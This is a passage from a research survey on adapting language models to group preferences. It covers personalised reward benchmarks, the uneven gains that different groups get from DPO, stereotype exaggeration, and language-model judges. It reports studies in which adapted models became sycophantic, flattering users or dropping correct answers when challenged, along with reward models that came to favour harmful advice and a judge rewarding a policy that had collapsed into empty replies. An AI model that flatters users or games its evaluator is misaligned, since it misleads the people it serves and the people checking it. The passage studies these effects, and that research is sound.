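| Adapted with random examples from the group | Its lead over the two versions above is the value of adaptation |
| Adapted with actively chosen examples | Its lead over random examples is the value of active learning |

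The last two versions need the same number of labels. The developer should also repeat the random draw several times, because one lucky or unlucky set of examples can decide the comparison. Random selection won often enough in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that the comparison should include it.

The fourth step matters because errors for different groups can cancel out in the average. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of the first but only 20% of the second prefer response A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both, but its average prediction of 50% matches the population average.

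### How much an adapted model could gain

A small gain may mean that the method is poor or that there was little to learn. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "room for personalisation" for the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the limit set by people's own consistency.

In the earlier example, 60% of raters chose X over Y with probability 0.9, and the other 40% chose X with probability 0.2. A pooled model that always predicts X is right 62% of the time. A model given each rater's group can predict X for the first group and Y for the second, which is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86% of the time. Adapting to the groups can therefore raise accuracy by at most 24 percentage points. No method can reach 100%, because raters don't always choose the same way.

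Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets that differed in how much users disagreed. On summaries of Reddit posts, five annotators all agreed on about half the pairs, and most methods did about equally well. On P-SOUPS, an artificial dataset built from opposing preferences, users disagreed on almost every pair, and results differed by up to 36% between methods.

GPO's results show why testing on one dataset isn't enough. It failed to learn the conflicting preferences in P-SOUPS, even with more training data. But on Personal-LLM, where reward models simulate users, GPO needed only 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user to perform close to a separate model trained on 100,000 of that user's comparisons.

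### PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench to test predictions about chatbot replies instead of survey answers. They took real conversations from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two anonymous models, and applied three filters in turn. The table shows how many comparisons remained after each filter, with the number of users in brackets.

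| Filter | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| The user made at least five comparisons | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Reasonable people could disagree about the replies | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Five language models did not all agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

The second filter removed requests such as sorting a list of numbers. The researchers applied it with GPT-4o-mini, after tuning the prompt until the model's labels matched their own 83% of the time. For the third filter, five language models judged each pair of replies in both orders, and the researchers dropped every pair on which all five agreed. They reasoned that either one reply was obviously better or the user had picked a nonsensical reply by mistake or as a joke.

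The third filter is a problem for anyone studying minorities because it deletes pairs on which language models agree. If the models make the same wrong generalization about what everybody likes, they will agree on exactly the pairs where a minority's real choice differs from their predictions.

Testing used half of the users, 89 from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. The last 30% of each user's conversations formed the test set, and the context examples came from the earlier ones. The table shows the share of choices each method predicted correctly. The ranges cover Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, except for VPL and PAL, which used only the two smaller models.

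| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no user information | 54–57% | 52–54% |
| The same judge with the best SynthesizeMe prompt | 55–62% | 52–58% |
| GPO | 54–58% | 55–56% |
| VPL | 55–57% | 58% |
| PAL | 57–61% | 54–57% |
| Pooled reward model | 68–71% | 62–64% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe personas | 67–72% | 62–64% |

The pooled model took no information about the user as input and still beat every method designed for personalisation. However, it had far more training data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered comparisons, about 23,000 from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM, including the test users' earlier choices. GPO, VPL and PAL learned from the filtered data, which had only 23 training users for Chatbot Arena and 280 for PRISM. Training the pooled model also adjusted the language model itself, which GPO leaves unchanged.

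The result therefore doesn't show that GPO would do worse with equal data. It still shows that a developer with these two datasets should try a pooled model first. Most Chatbot Arena users made too few comparisons for a personalised method to use, but a pooled model can learn from all of them. Adding personas to the pooled model raised its accuracy slightly in three of six cases, always within the margin of error.

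If users had split evenly on every pair, a model with no information about them would have been right about half the time. The pooled model's accuracy of about 70% means that most users leaned the same way on many of these pairs, even though language models disagreed on them. A benchmark for group adaptation should therefore select pairs on which members of different groups chose differently.

### Past choices and demographics

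PRISM records its users' backgrounds, so Ryan and colleagues could compare prompts built from a person's past choices with prompts listing the person's demographics. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the judge correctly predicted 57.8% of new choices from past choices, 53.9% from demographics, and 54.4% without any user information, so demographics didn't help.

The advantage of past choices over the demographic prompt shrank to about one point with the 8-billion-parameter model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the demographic prompt did better, by 55.0% to 52.2%. GPO, VPL and PAL, which also learn from past choices, beat the demographic prompt at every size tested, sometimes by only a few tenths of a point. Unlike the prompt, these methods had the benefit of training.

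Ryan and colleagues conclude that a developer who can collect only one kind of information should collect past choices. This conclusion fits the small models less well than the large one, but current models are much stronger than any of these. For groups, the finding suggests using demographic labels to recruit people and report results, and using members' choices to learn what they like.

The variety of those choices seems to matter too. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy with the largest model rose by about 0.8 points for each extra comparison a user supplied. Extra comparisons didn't bring the same gain on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suspect this is because PRISM limited people to about six conversations, so the extra comparisons often came from the same conversation on the same topic.

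They also checked whether the written personas described the right people. PRISM's participants had stated what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each statement matched a persona. With the largest model, 56% of personas matched their own user's statement, but 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen user's. The high rate of random matches makes the 56% weaker evidence of personalisation than it first appears, and most of the personas look generic.

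### Newer benchmarks

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to make personal preference the only difference between two answers. Its 2,830 questions, each from a different user, are about entertainment, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of points that its user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them.

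Human annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. The preferred answers scored about 3.4 points higher for meeting the user's needs. They also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so general quality was still somewhat informative about which answer was preferred. The annotators worked from the list of points and were not the users themselves.

By default, the test gives reward models no information about the user. In this setting, the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Adding users' past questions to the prompt made existing reward models less accurate. They did better when a separate trained model first turned this history into a list of likely needs, which suggests that reward models have trouble using raw history.

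Ma and colleagues also trained GPO and a pooled reward model on the same small set of filtered Chatbot Arena data. GPO scored 67% on lifestyle and 68% on society, compared with 58% and 61% for the pooled model, and the two scored about the same on entertainment. The pooled model's large lead in PersonalRewardBench is therefore probably due in large part to its extra training data. But GPO's lead here may not come from personalisation, since each user in the benchmark has only one question and the researchers had to modify GPO to fit this format.

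A reward model's accuracy matters only if it leads to better answers. To test whether it does, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small policy, and to train that policy with PPO. A language model then scored the answers against each user's list. The table shows the rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and the quality of the answers, where 1 means both measures rank the reward models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

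| Benchmark | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark did better, but it had an advantage because the final scores used the same lists of needs. And with only six models, a rank correlation has to be close to 0.9 to be unlikely to occur by chance. None of these benchmarks has been shown to be able to replace a test of the written answers.

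Personalised scoring can still improve the text people receive. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared a personalised ranking model with four general reward models at picking one of 64 candidate texts. The personalised model's picks scored highest on all nine datasets, but its lead over the best general model was only 0.01 to 0.05 on a word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 1.

### Thirteen groups with equal budgets

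In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao and colleagues (not the GPO team) measured what adaptation improved and what else it changed. They adapted each of four open models to 13 US groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods: a one-line description in the prompt, fine-tuning on preferred replies, and DPO. This produced 156 adapted versions.

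The training data came from OpinionQA. A language model turned each survey question into a casual request for an opinion and wrote replies arguing for each answer. In each group's training pairs, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply for another. Groups within a category received equal numbers of pairs, from 13,500 for each gender to 28,170 for each political side, so this was not a few-shot test.

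The main measure was mode match on 265 held-out questions. To test whether a gain was specific to the group, the researchers used questions where two groups in the same category differed in their most common answer. They compared how often a model picked one group's answer after adaptation to that group and after adaptation to the other.

| Method | Adapted to this group | Adapted to another group |
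|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Description in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred replies | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

With DPO, the first figure rose and the second fell slightly. If the models had only learned to give popular answers, both would have risen. The difference was largest for politics, at about 27 points, and smallest for marital status, at 7. Even so, the DPO models did not give the group's most common answer on most of these questions.

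The prompt was a weak baseline. It identified the user as a member of the group, but included no instruction to answer as a member would and no examples of the group's opinions.

Some groups gained more than others from the same budget. The table shows mode match on all held-out questions before and after DPO, averaged over the four models. It covers the three categories in which the difference between groups was larger than chance would explain.

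| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% |
| Women | 39% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 44% |
| Never married | 40% | 49% |
| Married or living with a partner | 40% | 45% |

Every group gained, but some gained more than others, which an average would have hidden. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained about six points more (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 11.4). Women gained about three times as much as men and overtook them. The differences by education and income were too small to distinguish from chance.

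### Side effects that ran in opposite directions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues measured it in seven ways. Three concerned replies to Reddit users who asked whether they had behaved badly when the community thought they had. The other four concerned factual questions, some that included a user's mistaken belief and some followed by the challenge "Are you sure?"

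None of these tests named a group, and the DPO models answered without a description of the user, so any change came from the earlier training. Models adapted to Democrats became more validating of the Reddit authors, and models adapted to Republicans became less validating by about the same amount. The decrease for Republicans appeared in all four base models, and the increase for Democrats appeared in three.

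The Democrat-adapted models flattered authors more than the Republican-adapted models did, but when challenged they switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often, on about 10% of questions compared with 13%. Averaging all seven measures into one sycophancy score hides these opposing differences because they partly cancel out. In 9 of the 52 DPO versions, the average barely changed even though at least one measure moved by more than a standard deviation.

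Some of the change may come from the models applying opinions from training to new cases rather than from sycophancy. In one case, the author had left work for five hours to be with his grandmother in hospital, then taken a shorter lunch break after his supervisor complained. The Democrat-adapted model blamed the employer, and the Republican-adapted model defended workplace rules. The most similar training question asked whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family, and the two groups' most common answers were opposite.

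Zhao and colleagues treat the unequal gains as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of unfairness. Some groups' opinions may have been further from the base model's original answers. Members of other groups may have agreed less with one another, which makes the group's most common answer harder to learn. In either case, the same procedure could help one group less without treating it worse.

As a control for that investigation, they propose dividing the respondents at random into artificial groups and adapting a model to each. More generally, a developer could build artificial groups that differ only in how much their members agree, and see whether the gains differ in the same way. Repeating the training would also help, since Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once.

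Whatever explains the gap, a Republican user gets a less well-matched model, and the developer still has to decide whether to allocate more labels to that group.

### Stereotypes and flattened disagreement

A model that reacts strongly to a group's name may be repeating a stereotype. Suppose 58% of men and 62% of women support a policy, and the unadapted model predicts 60% for everyone. After adaptation, it predicts 40% for men and 80% for women. The adapted model gets the direction and the average right, but it predicts a gap of 40 points when the actual gap is 4.

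*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives a simple check:

improvement = distance from the group before adaptation − distance after adaptation

For men, the distance rises from 2 points to 18, so the improvement is −16. The result for women is the same. The test should include questions on which the groups barely differ, because exaggeration is easiest to see there. A developer should also test reworded descriptions of the group, since a faithful model's answers shouldn't change much with the wording.

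An adapted model can exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. Scoring each group separately can miss both errors, but comparing the predicted gap between groups with the real gap catches them.

A model can also understate disagreement within a group. If members split 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers, one model might predict 70%, 30% and 0%, and another 60%, 30% and 10%. Both misplace a tenth of the probability, but the first gives none to an answer that one member in ten holds. Reports should therefore list the group's less common answers that a model never gives.

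Training on a group's most common answer is likely to erase minority views within the group. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, their method rejected every other answer, including those of large minorities. It also left out people with no political leaning. It put divorced, separated and widowed people in one "previously married" group, so a good score for that group is weak evidence that the model reflects widows' preferences.

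### Harmful preferences and lost abilities

If a group has harmful preferences, a model that copies them will score well on a measure of fit. Each group's version of the model therefore needs to be tested on the same set of dangerous requests, with limits that don't depend on what the group likes. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for personalisation within universal safety limits. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests one way to do this, in which a shared safety model filters what the personalised reward favours.

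General benchmarks may not reveal that an adapted model has learned harmful preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained reward models on harmful advice in a narrow area. Two of the models preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of test pairs from other areas, yet their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points. The experiment did not involve group preferences, but a reward model trained on one community's harmful norms could change in a similar way.

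Adaptation can also damage abilities unrelated to the group. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was good at judging safety and reasoning and trained it on individual users' preferences. On the two datasets with strong disagreement, it predicted those preferences better but lost up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. Little changed on the Reddit summaries, where users mostly agreed.

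The researchers call this loss a "personalisation tax". It may be smaller for methods such as GPO that do not change the language model's weights, but the scores those methods produce can still favour worse answers. Comparing general test results before and after adaptation, separately for each group, would show which groups are affected.

### Judges that reward the wrong thing

Most of these tests use a language model as the judge. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, one policy's win rate rose after the policy had collapsed into empty replies, so someone also has to read a sample of the answers. A judge may also share the adapted model's stereotypes, and so prefer an answer that fits its stereotype of a Republican or a Nigerian to one that a real member of the group would choose.

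Researchers usually check the judge by comparing it with human annotators, but average agreement can be misleading here too. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of annotators and always disagrees with the rest, who all agree with each other. A judge that copies the majority agrees with 90% of annotators but never with the minority.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes two remedies. If annotators' groups are known, researchers can run the check separately in each group and require the judge to pass in all of them. If the groups are unknown, researchers can test whether replacing a person's label with the judge's makes the labels agree more than people's labels normally do. A judge that does this fails, because it hides real differences of opinion.

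Human raters who guess what somebody else would like can be as wrong as a model. In the test of welfare-aware training, 13 people ranked answers for invented personas and agreed with each other no more often than chance.

### Asking members of the group

The people an adapted model is meant to serve are best placed to judge it. Some of the studies described earlier came close to testing models this way. The 50 people who tested FSPO judged answers for themselves, but as individuals rather than as members of a group. Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators in India and Brazil which responses were more typical of their country's values, not which they would want.

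A stronger test would let members write their own prompts and choose among unlabelled answers, shown in random order. One answer would come from the pooled model, one from the model adapted to their group, and one from a model adapted to another group. If members like the last two equally, the adaptation has improved the writing without fitting it to the group's preferences.

Such a test needs more people than most studies recruit. If members prefer the adapted answer 55% of the time, a developer needs about 780 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they prefer it 60% of the time, about 190 are enough. These numbers apply to each group separately, so testing five groups for a 55% preference takes about 3,900 judgements. Several judgements from one person are not independent, so it is better to ask many members a few questions each.

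Asking people to choose between finished answers also doesn't test what happens in a conversation. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* calls for studies of whether people can find other points of view, steer the model predictably and correct its mistaken assumptions about them. Being able to correct those assumptions matters most to members who differ from their group. For example, a vegetarian in a region known for its barbecue should be able to mention their diet once and get vegetarian recipes from then on.

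After releasing an adapted model, a developer can keep testing it by giving the pooled model to a random share of consenting users in each group. Comparing how often each set of users rephrases a question, corrects the model or switches the adaptation off would show whether the gain lasts in everyday use. The comparison has to be made separately for each group and run long enough to include people who stop using the product, because the users it serves worst may leave first.
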